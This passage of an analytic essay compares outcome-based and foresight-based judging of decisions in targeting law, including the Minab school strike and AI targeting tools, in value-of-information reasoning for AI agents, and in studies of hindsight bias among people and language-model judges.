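Luck makes some legal difference in version D. An attack on civilians is a grave breach of the Protocol only if it causes death or serious injury, and every member state has a duty to prosecute grave breaches. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, and its definition does not mention death or injury. Luck probably makes a bigger difference in practice. Hathaway and Khan describe how American officers reviewed strikes in Iraq and Syria after someone had alleged civilian casualties. When the reviewers did not find that civilians had probably been hurt, they generally did no legal analysis. Under the rules, a strike is judged by what could be expected beforehand, but the people who apply them mostly start from a bad result, so a careless strike on an empty house may never come to their attention.

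### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach at all

For the family in version B, the dispute is mainly about reparation. A state is internationally responsible when it breaches an obligation, under rules that Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) traces to articles the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. If the strike was a breach, the commander's government owes the family's state full reparation. Otherwise, it may offer money out of sympathy or nothing. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, as the ICRC casebook notes, but this only attributes the strike to the state and does not make it wrongful.

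Those who call it a breach rely on the treaty's wording. The drafters included "wilfully" in the definition of the grave breach but not in the basic rule against attacking civilians, so the basic rule seems to depend only on whom the attack hit. State responsibility in general does not depend on anyone's state of mind unless the rule in question requires it. On this view, the commander in version B is blameless, but her state has still killed nine people it had no right to attack. Otherwise, the family's relatives would bear the whole loss from someone else's mistake.

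On the other side, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that the rules as a whole imply that an army that obeys them all does not break the law merely by killing a civilian by mistake. Pacholska adds that to "direct" an attack at someone implies an aim, and that the law cannot demand the impossible. She cites a 2005 decision in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shells had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. She also cites a 2017 decision in which the High Court in London described the rule as a ban on "intentional attacks".

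These decisions offer weak support. The first dealt with damage from shelling, not mistaken identity. The High Court's case was about arms exports, and the court may not have needed its remark to decide it. Milanovic also points out that states often pay victims without admitting liability, which could mean that they don't see reasonable mistakes as breaches. But as Pacholska replies, they also do this after clear violations, including Kunduz. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* also examines a middle position, in which the strike is a breach but the mistake relieves the state of responsibility for it.

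Milanovic's view fits better with the rest of the treaty. It would be odd to require only feasible checks and then hold an army in breach for missing something no feasible check would have shown. But who should pay need not depend on how good the decision was. A government could compensate the family for the deaths its bomb caused without finding the commander at fault. Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states liable for serious violations without proof of fault, though states have not taken this up.

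### When the same forces repeat the same mistakes

Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. In March 2017, for example, the military struck a supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, based on a single report that was almost six months old. It had about a minute of video from before and after the strike. Another target on the same list, a supposed weapons factory, had once been a bakery. The military concluded that the strikes had killed ten civilians.

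Near Raqqa, a special operations team decided that white bags in a walled compound held explosives and hit a truck leaving the compound. The team saw what looked like a second explosion, took it as confirmation and bombed three buildings. Reviewers later concluded that the apparent second explosion was an effect of the first blast against a nearby building, and that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. They advised against a full investigation because it would produce no new lessons.

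Judging one commander and one strike at a time can miss faults in the procedure they follow. Suppose that 5 per cent of strikes approved on a minute of video hit the wrong people. Each commander can say that the odds were 19 to 1 in his favour. But whoever approved the procedure for a hundred such strikes should have expected about five to hit the wrong people, and the chance that none would was less than 1 per cent. Hathaway, who wrote the article's reform proposals without Khan, argues that failing to fix a system with predictable errors can itself be reckless, even when no individual in it was reckless. She would read the duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions as requiring states to learn from their mistakes.

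The main argument against her is that war is uncertain and that a person should answer only for his own choices. The Pentagon's manual requires "due regard" for civilian casualties rather than every possible precaution, and it does not count "mere poor military judgment" as a violation by itself. Jens Ohlin, a professor of criminal law, argues that if courts treated recklessness as intent, they would have to condemn even lawful strikes on military targets, where commanders often know that some civilians will die. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

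Ohlin's argument supports caution about convicting individuals, but it does not apply to a duty on the state. Repeated mistakes also matter to the reasonable commander test, since an officer who knows that the last ten reports of this kind were wrong cannot reasonably trust the eleventh. But she may not know. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, whose chapter the Lieber Institute article summarises, point out that a military controls which of its members learn what. If it never tells commanders about earlier mistakes, their next ones will look more reasonable. The solution is to apply the ex ante standard to the people who designed the procedure and had the records.

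### Whose viewpoint the reasonable commander takes

Suppose that in version B a foot patrol could have searched the farmhouse before the strike, but would have risked an ambush. A reasonable officer might refuse to send it, while a reasonable farmer living next door would think the search obviously necessary. The test gives no answer until someone decides whose idea of "reasonable" to use.

The legal scholar Valentin Jeutner compares the reasonable commander with the "reasonable person" of English and American law, whom judges use to assess everyday carelessness. Both tests require the person deciding to imagine how someone else would see the situation. The Lieber Institute article discusses whether this imagined person should be a soldier or an ordinary person, and whether a commander may care more about her own country's civilians than about foreigners. It also cites studies in which people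 with more power were worse at empathising, which is a problem for a test based on someone with the power to order an air strike.

The argument for judging commanders from a military viewpoint is that outsiders do not know what a drone camera can miss or what harm an hour's delay can do. Britain adopted this viewpoint when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that the presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops. But soldiers who judge other soldiers may come to regard whatever their army usually does as reasonable. The best viewpoint probably depends on the question. Military experience is a good guide to what the evidence meant and which checks were possible, but it gives an officer no special authority on how much risk her soldiers should accept to spare a stranger's family. The family's view should count on that question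 too.

### Whether a commander may rely on an AI system

Commanders increasingly receive their information through software that finds and ranks possible targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in a demonstration several years ago, a US Army corps using one such program, the Maven Smart System, needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In March 2026 the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But the person making the final decision may still lack good grounds for accepting the software's ranking. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons distract from these advisory tools, which armies already use.

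Pacholska thinks existing law can deal with the problem, and tests this on an imaginary case. A system guarding a base flags a group approaching in the dark. They are villagers fleeing an attack, carrying machetes for protection, and they do not respond to lights and warnings. The commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and he authorises fire. If no other check was feasible, Pacholska finds no breach, and she sees no legal difference between false information from an AI system and false information from the sentries. If the system had fired on its own without that check, there would have been a breach, and the state would be responsible because its commander chose to use such a weapon.

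Her argument is persuasive as long as the sentries provide a second opinion. If they look at the group only after an alarm has led them to expect attackers, or if the "check" consists of reading the same screen, the commander has only one source. He also needs to know how often the system is wrong in the conditions he faces. Suppose a tool correctly flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians, in an area with 20 fighters and 980 civilians. It will flag 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so almost three-quarters of the people it flags are civilians. A commander who had heard only that the tool was "95 per cent accurate" might honestly believe that most of them were fighters.

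Refusing to use such a system could be a fault too. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an article on US Army artillery, argues that good faith increasingly depends on whether commanders used their information-processing tools reasonably, though they need not accept every recommendation. It also raises the question of whether a commander who fails to understand or use an available system that reduces uncertainty still meets the duty to assess the available information in good faith. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, neither of Australia's two main doctrines on lawful targeting settles what standard applies to a soldier acting on an AI recommendation.

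Bo (2025) rejects the idea that mistakes in war must always leave gaps in accountability, whether or not autonomous weapons are involved. Pacholska similarly thinks the gap in the sentries' case comes from the older rule on reasonable mistakes, not from AI. She is less sure how to classify false intelligence from an AI system. Lawyers could call it a mistake of fact, which raises the question of whether the mistake was reasonable, or a technical error like a jammed bomb release, which they traditionally do not count as a breach. She warns against treating every AI failure as a technical error, and evidence from the war in Yemen supports this warning. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators kept blaming civilian deaths on "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures. If a commander relies on a tool after its errors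 have become known, a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

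## What counts as information available at the time

Reviewers judge a commander by the information "reasonably available" when he decided, and they can judge a doctor or an AI agent the same way. But some information is much more available than the rest. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. How bad her decision was depends on where the allergy was recorded.

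| Where the information was | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|
| In view | On the page she was reading when she wrote the prescription |
| Held but not used | In a letter that she read last month and did not think of |
| Obtainable at reasonable cost | In the patient's memory, if she had asked |
| Known to someone else in the organisation | In the allergy clinic's records, on a system she cannot open |

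She should have noticed the record on the page and remembered the letter, though forgetting the letter is easier to forgive than missing the record. Whether she should have asked the patient depends on how much effort asking takes, and here it takes about five seconds. She could not have used the clinic's record if she couldn't open the system and had no reason to suspect that the record existed. In that case the fault lies with the hospital, which kept allergy records where prescribing doctors could not see them.

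The boundaries between these layers are not sharp. If the letter is in a filing cabinet, the doctor has it in one sense, but she may need an afternoon to find it.

### Why the standard needs a duty to look

Constructive knowledge extends the ex ante standard to information that the decision-maker could have obtained with reasonable effort. Without it, decision-makers could avoid blame by staying ignorant. For example, one doctor asks every patient about allergies and another never asks. The first will sometimes misjudge an unclear answer, such as a rash in childhood. The second prescribes penicillin to everyone, and because most people tolerate it, each prescription is reasonable given what he knows. A reviewer who looked only at what each doctor knew could fault the first but never the second, which would give other doctors a reason to stop asking.

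Hayashi writes in the Lieber Institute article that attackers who err because they failed to check available information act "unreasonably and in bad faith". They do act unreasonably, but not necessarily in bad faith, since a tired officer who skips a check may sincerely want to spare civilians.

Constructive knowledge can also reintroduce hindsight. Suppose a drug is dangerous for one patient in ten million, and a doctor does not order the expensive test that would identify such patients. If one of them dies, a reviewer might reason that the doctor should have known, because the test would have revealed the danger. But the doctor didn't know, as the reviewer does, that this was the patient to test. A fair reviewer would treat the failure to look as a separate decision and ask how likely the search was, beforehand, to find anything that mattered. By that standard, the doctor was right not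 to order the test. The doctor who never asks about penicillin still decides badly, even with patients who turn out to have no allergy.

### When to look further

Looking takes time and money, so the duty needs a limit. The usual rule in decision theory is to seek information when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Information has a benefit in this sense only if it could change what the decision-maker does:

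Value of a check = average EV of the best act after seeing the answer − EV of the best act without it

Suppose an AI agent is freeing up space on a company's servers and finds an old folder. Deleting a folder that nobody uses is worth 10, deleting one that a program still needs is worth -500, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. In the company's experience, 10 in every 1,000 such folders are still in use. Deleting all 1,000 would gain 9,900 and lose 5,000, so deleting has an expected value of 4.9 per folder. Without more information, the agent should delete the folder.

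The AI could first read a log of when programs last opened the folder. The log is an imperfect guide, because a virus scan may open an unused folder and some programs run only once a year.

| | Still in use | Unused |
|---|---|---|
| **Log shows recent activity** | 9 | 20 |
| **Log shows no recent activity** | 1 | 970 |

If the log shows recent activity, the chance that the folder is in use rises from 1 per cent to 31 per cent (9 in 29). Deleting it then has an expected value of about −148, so the agent should leave it alone. If the log shows no activity, the agent should still delete the folder. Across 1,000 folders, it gains 9,700 from deleting unused ones and loses 500 from deleting one that is in use, an average of 9.2 per folder. Deleting without reading the log has an expected value of 4.9, so reading it adds 4.3. If the effort of reading subtracts 0.1, an agent that deletes without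 reading the log has decided badly, even though the deletion would do no harm 99 times in 100.

The agent could also ask an engineer who always knows the answer but whose time costs 6. If the agent has not read the log, her answer is worth only 5, so it should not ask. If the log shows recent activity, her answer is worth 6.9, because it would let the agent delete the 20 unused folders among those 29. If the log shows no recent activity, her answer is worth about 0.5. The agent should therefore read the log every time and ask her only about folders with recent activity.

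Rough estimates are often good enough for this. If only 5 folders in 1,000 were still in use, reading the log would be worth about 2, still twenty times its cost. Having no idea how often such folders are in use, or assuming they never are, is a more serious mistake.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of the public account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

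The building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which cites Amnesty International's study of satellite images, a wall was built between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own three entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and a website. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly drew up the strike's coordinates from that entry without checking whether it was current.

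An American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

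Central Command's staff were also using Palantir's Maven software, and some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to American media reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that investigators had found compressed timetables and heavy reliance on AI among the causes of the strike.

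Earlier, in March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. The two accounts are compatible, because people could have left the wrong entry in the database and then relied on the software to catch it.

### What was available in Minab, and to whom

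A reviewer can easily conclude that "the Americans" could have known, since the analyst did know, but it is harder to say whether each group involved could have known.

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Told the people who kept the target database, if there was a way to do so |
| Central Command's targeting staff | The database listed the building as military | Compared the entry with recent images or searched for the site online |
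| Senior commanders | Some intelligence on possible targets was out of date | Ordered more vetting, or left unchecked targets off the first day's list |
| Officials in charge of the databases | Government auditors had reported long-standing faults in 2020 | Connected the analysts' tool to the target database |

Albergotti writes that reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer study by image-analysis software. The best defence of the targeting staff is that, without an older picture to compare with the current one, they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. This fairly describes the information they had, but leaves out what they could have obtained. The building was a fixed target that the military had probably listed long before the war, and an internet search could have revealed the school.

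The staff also had general reasons to distrust old entries. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Even if only one old entry in a thousand was actually a school, a short search could be well worth the time.

Lack of time is a better excuse. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays a report by CNN, says analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a basic check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take roughly 167 hours, or a working day for 21 people. The full list was longer, and a proper check of a difficult site takes more than ten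 minutes. But planners who ran out of time could have held back the targets that nobody had checked. Most buildings can be struck a day later, though an army may lose the advantage of surprise by waiting.

The playground is easy to spot in a satellite image once you know the building was a school, so a reviewer should be wary of calling it obvious. But the analyst noted the change seven years before the strike, when no children's deaths had prompted a closer look. This is good evidence that a trained person could have seen it, though not that everyone who glanced at the image would have.

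The case against the commanders depends on warnings that the Pentagon has not released, so outsiders cannot yet judge how bad the decision to strike was. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". If they were warned about the Minab site specifically, they had the decisive information and approved the strike anyway. If they were warned only that many entries were old, they did not know about the school but had a strong reason to order more checks.

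The note was probably not available to the commanders in practice. They would have needed to know that the separate tool existed, have access to it and think of searching it for this building. Talbert and Wolfendale make a similar allowance for drone operators, who could hardly be expected to go beyond their authority to find hidden target data, as the Lieber Institute article puts it. Officials higher up decided to run two systems for years without a link between them, and that is the decision to examine. They had far more than 48 hours to think about it.

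The staff who relied on Maven made a different kind of mistake. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the data was sound. A missing warning is evidence only if the program is more likely to give one when the data is bad. If the program never checks the age of an entry, it will give no warning about age whether the entry is good or bad, so the lack of one should not change anyone's estimate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a "data-fusion" program, and users could easily assume that a program that combines data also compares it. Asking the people who ran it could have corrected this assumption. Palantir may have had no duty to check the data, but its reply leaves open whether it had told users that the program would not do so.

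The information available can also change during a strike. Three missiles struck in succession. After the first, according to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If anyone watching could see children before the later missiles were launched, the available information had changed, and so had the decision to be judged. If all three missiles followed a fixed programme, nobody could have acted on new information, and a reviewer should ask whether there was a good reason to plan the strike that way.

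Just Security concludes that the failure to verify the target was probably unlawful but that a war crimes conviction is unlikely, because nobody seems to have known that the building was a school. It suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law instead. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it through negligence or worse. The charge suits a case about neglected checks, but prosecutors would have to tie the failure to one person, which is difficult when it was spread over several offices and many years.

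An investigator from outside Central Command handed in findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews. In June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing", according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had published nothing, O'Connor reports. The public still does not know whether commanders ordered an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target, what Maven showed its users, or what anyone saw between the first missile and the last.

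### What an AI agent has available

An AI agent can use whatever is in its *context window*, the text its language model can process at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of the tools it has used. If a user writes that the payroll folder must be kept and the agent deletes it, the agent has failed like the doctor who missed the allergy on the page in front of her. But a context window can hold hundreds of pages, and a model may overlook a line in the middle. A developer who fills the window with irrelevant documents shares the blame for such an oversight.

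Most of the information that an agent holds but does not use is information its model learned in training and failed to recall. Suppose the old folder's name ends in a code that marks live databases, and the agent deletes the folder anyway. A reviewer can ask the same model what the code means in several fresh sessions. If the model nearly always answers correctly, it held the fact. But the question reminds the model of the code, and the original task may not have done so. A fairer test is to rerun the whole task many times and count how often the agent takes the code into account.

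Facts from training also go out of date, such as which version of a program a company uses or who runs a department. Like the entry for the school in Minab, they were once correct. The agent should look up anything that can change, even if it remembers an answer.

What an agent can find out depends on its tools, which may not work when needed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer service agent that looks up each customer's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when it has reached its lookup limit. The order history was then unavailable to the agent, but it could know that the lookup had failed and could have told the customer that it had not seen the orders. The paper also describes a programming agent that misses a bug because the software around the model does not pass on all the error messages. That agent has no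 sign that anything is missing, so the fault lies with the people who wrote the software.

The operator, the company that runs the agent, may also withhold records. For example, the agent might not be able to open another department's register of folders still in use. There can be good reasons for this. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the causes of incidents, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can use that access to reach private data. But an operator that withholds the register should not let the agent decide alone which folders to delete. Someone with access could check the agent's list at little risk to the data. If the operator neither shares the register nor has the list checked, a wrong deletion may result from the operator's bad decision even though the agent's was reasonable.

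### If the agent can look up almost anything

Some agents can search a company's files, its old emails and the web within seconds. After almost any failure, a reviewer can name a search that would have prevented it. If everything the agent could have found counts as available, a reviewer using the ex ante standard will condemn almost all the same decisions as one using the outcome standard.

But the agent had to choose that search from many others. Suppose there are 10,000 possible searches, each with a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a danger that would do 500 units of harm. Running them all has an expected benefit of 5 units. If each search uses resources worth 0.01 units, running them all uses 100, so the agent should run none of them. If one of the dangers then occurs, the search that would have revealed it will look obvious because the reviewer knows which danger occurred.

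A reviewer can guard against this by asking whether the same search would be worth doing in every similar case. Reading the log before deleting a folder is worth doing every time, and so is comparing a target's entry with a recent image. Reading every email that mentions the folder probably isn't, unless there is already another reason for doubt.

The objection is partly right, because the duty to look grows as looking gets easier. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison of targets with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. A commander who had such a check and skipped it would have much less excuse than Rendulic had in the Arctic winter. An army that never asked for one would also have to explain why. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely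 ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

### If the agent never stops checking

Under the value-of-information rule, an agent with a duty to look should stop checking when another check would lose more than it gains. When the log shows no recent activity, asking the engineer would gain 0.5 and lose 6, so the agent should delete the folder without asking. Delay counts as a loss too, so a doctor whose patient could die within minutes cannot wait for the allergy clinic to call back. Repeating a check also adds little if it draws on the same source, since ten queries to an outdated database will return the same outdated entry.

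The rule depends on the agent's estimates, however, and these can be wrong in either direction. An overconfident agent will check too rarely because it underestimates how likely it is to be wrong, and so how useful a check would be. An overcautious agent will check too often, which takes time and can also make the checks less useful. If it sends an engineer forty requests for approval a day, she may start approving them without reading them, and her answers will then be less informative than the agent estimated.

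The agent can often avoid the problem by choosing an action that is easy to undo. Suppose it can move the folder to cheap storage, which frees the same space, and restore it if a program stops working. The loss from a mistake might then be 20 instead of 500. Moving a folder with recent activity now has an expected value of about 0.7, so the agent should move it whatever the log shows, and reading the log adds no value.

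## How knowing the result changes the verdict, in people and in language models

A reviewer who has worked out what a decision-maker could have known usually also knows how the decision turned out. In experiments, people rate the same decision lower when it ends badly, even if they know the odds and think the result should not count. Some language models have shown this bias more strongly than people. An agent that writes notes to itself after each job can also draw a lesson from one unlucky result and follow it later.

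### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate fifteen medical decisions. In the first, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking behind it.

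The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. On this scale, 1 means the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 means the two choices were equally good. Six other pairs of cases also differed only in the result.

| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart operation, doctor decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
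| Heart operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver operation, doctor decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a test for a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing one of two tests, which then points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choosing one of two tests, which then points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

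The average gap was 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. The design probably understates the bias, because each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more about the patient than the description said, so a death would suggest that he had missed something. Baron and Hershey had told them he knew nothing more, and the patient, who presumably had no such hidden knowledge, was also rated lower after a failure. The gap was smaller for patients (0.48) than for doctors (0.83), so suspicion may explain part of the doctors' gap. With only 20 students, the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance.

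In the foot infection case, the test was so inaccurate that the doctor should have prescribed the antibiotic whatever it showed, so ordering the test was pointless. The students rated ordering it as mildly correct whether or not the treatment worked, so even a bad outcome did not help them notice the mistake.

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. Bad results often follow from bad decisions, so people may learn the useful habit of judging decisions by their results and then apply it where it doesn't belong. A death also draws attention to the arguments against operating and makes the 8 per cent risk seem to matter more. Some people may even treat luck as a personal quality. The second explanation fits their finding, from bets on money, that people rated a gambler's thinking more highly when the option he had turned down did badly.

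### People who say the result should not count

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, in which either the doctor or the patient decided and the patient either lived or died, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Participants also had to state the 8 per cent risk correctly before giving a rating, which rules out their having overlooked it.

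The researchers measured the bias with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. They found effects of 0.77 and 1.1. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about the death about 71 per cent of the time with an effect of 0.77, and 78 per cent with an effect of 1.1. The effects for the original students were 0.21 to 0.53, though *d* is calculated differently when the same people give both ratings.

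Among people who said a judge should not take the outcome into account, the effect was still 0.64, though this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 1.08). Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the outcome should count only after people had given their rating, and the result people had read about influenced their answers, so those who rejected outcomes after a success may differ from those who rejected them after a death. Even so, a reviewer's agreement with the ex ante standard is not enough reason to trust her to be fair.

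### How the two errors add up

In these experiments, the researchers told people the odds. Real reviewers often have to estimate the risk themselves, and hindsight bias can distort their estimates. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. He gave people short scenarios and asked how likely various endings were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to answer as people who did not know would have. Baron and Hershey report that those who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than those who didn't. Knowing the ending also changed which details people considered relevant. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism", according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a summary on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety.

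Both errors can affect how a reviewer rates a surgeon whose patient dies. Suppose the reviewer's inflated estimate of the risk lowers the surgeon's rating by half a point on the students' scale, and the death itself lowers it by another 0.9. Showing the reviewer the true risk would restore at most half a point of the 1.4 lost.

Asking for the estimate and the verdict separately can help tell the errors apart. If the bypass patient can expect to reach 70 once he survives the operation, then operating gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. A reviewer who thinks after the death that the risk must have been 20 per cent should still calculate an average of 12 years and approve. The operation would shorten his life on average only if the risk were above a third. A reviewer who puts the risk at 20 per cent and condemns the decision might fairly reply that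 an early death matters more than an average suggests, but that argument applies equally to decisions about patients who survived.

In a 2023 experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, people read about someone taking a risk, estimated the chance of harm, and then learned whether harm had occurred. Those who learned of a bad result then gave higher estimates of the risk and judged the person more negligent, more to blame and more deserving of punishment. The two groups' initial estimates had been no different, so writing down a number first did not prevent this effect. Showing people both endings side by side made the gaps small for everything except blame and punishment, where people may have reasons other than confusion for caring about the result.

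### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, so it matters whether these graders make the same errors as people. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) put Kneer and Skoczeń's questions to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, running each model 100 times. They first asked the model to estimate the risk, then gave it back that estimate with either a neutral or a bad result and asked it six questions about probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

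The largest effect among people in this experiment was *d* = 0.83. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 answered all six questions significantly more harshly after the bad result, with effects from *d* = 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro did so only on the two questions about probability, but it gave just 28 usable responses.

These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a model's answers vary less from run to run and *d* divides by that variation. The typical spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. That difference alone would raise a human effect of 0.83 to about 1.5. It cannot account for effects of 4 or 5, so some models must also have changed their average answers more than people did.

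Seeing both endings together did not help every model. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed between the endings, and it put the risk at exactly 50 per cent for both in all 99 usable runs, but it still assigned more blame after the bad ending. Claude 2.1's effect for negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, which is still large, and its effect for blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. Llama 2's effects grew on every question except one. Much newer models have replaced all four, so these results are mainly a warning that a remedy that works for people may fail or backfire with a particular model.

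More recent studies have looked at medical records, where later entries can reveal how a case ended. In 2026 Misaki Matsuura and colleagues compared models' judgments of clinical timelines, and Nakayashiki reports that the judgments shifted as hindsight would predict when the models saw the complete timeline. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested systems that had to make decisions at successive points in a hospital case. When the systems had the whole record from the start, they relied on evidence before it would have been available. The study checked for this separately from clinical quality, since a system can reach the right diagnosis with evidence that no doctor had yet.

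### Whether it helps to tell a model to ignore the result

The obvious remedy is an instruction to set the result aside. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Suppose that a glass falls off a table and may or may not break. In separate sessions, the model estimated the chance of each outcome in one of four ways:

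1. It did not know what had happened.
2. It learned the outcome, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.
3. It learned the outcome and got the same question about what it would have predicted, without the instruction to ignore it.
4. It learned the outcome and then simply estimated its probability, where the right answer is close to 100 per cent.

Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher than the first. It was slightly lower in the four set-ups Jhang tested this way: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. Gemini's estimate at high effort was about 4 percentage points too low. The models may have overcorrected, and the wording of the question or their familiarity with these public examples could also have contributed, but Jhang leaves the cause open.

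Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points for Gemini at high effort. Both effects were below the 5 points that Jhang had set beforehand as the smallest difference of interest. Even without the instruction, Gemini's estimates would have stayed about 3 points below its foresight estimates.

Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single number. This brought Gemini at high effort almost exactly back to its foresight estimates. But on the fourth task, it increased gpt-oss-120b's error by more than 10 points, while reducing Sonnet's by about 4.

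The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that models largely overcame the problem between 2023 and 2026. Jhang's models estimated the probability of everyday events and did not judge anyone's decision. They could have no hindsight bias about a broken glass and still rate an agent's decision lower because the agent's customer lost money.

An instruction to ignore later knowledge can also fail. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, report that models asked to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date often use facts that became available only afterwards. This is probably harder than Jhang's task, in which the model could see exactly which sentence to disregard, because facts learned in training have no such marker. When the result is only in the file, removing it is safer than telling the model to ignore it. A person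 who has heard the result cannot forget it on request, but a model in a new session can be given a record that stops just before the result.

### When an agent learns from bad luck

Many agents now keep notes on their past runs and read them before the next job. If a note treats a failure caused by chance as a mistake, the agent may later abandon a good choice. Nakayashiki tested whether this happens in the experiment with two tools and 256 invented workplaces.

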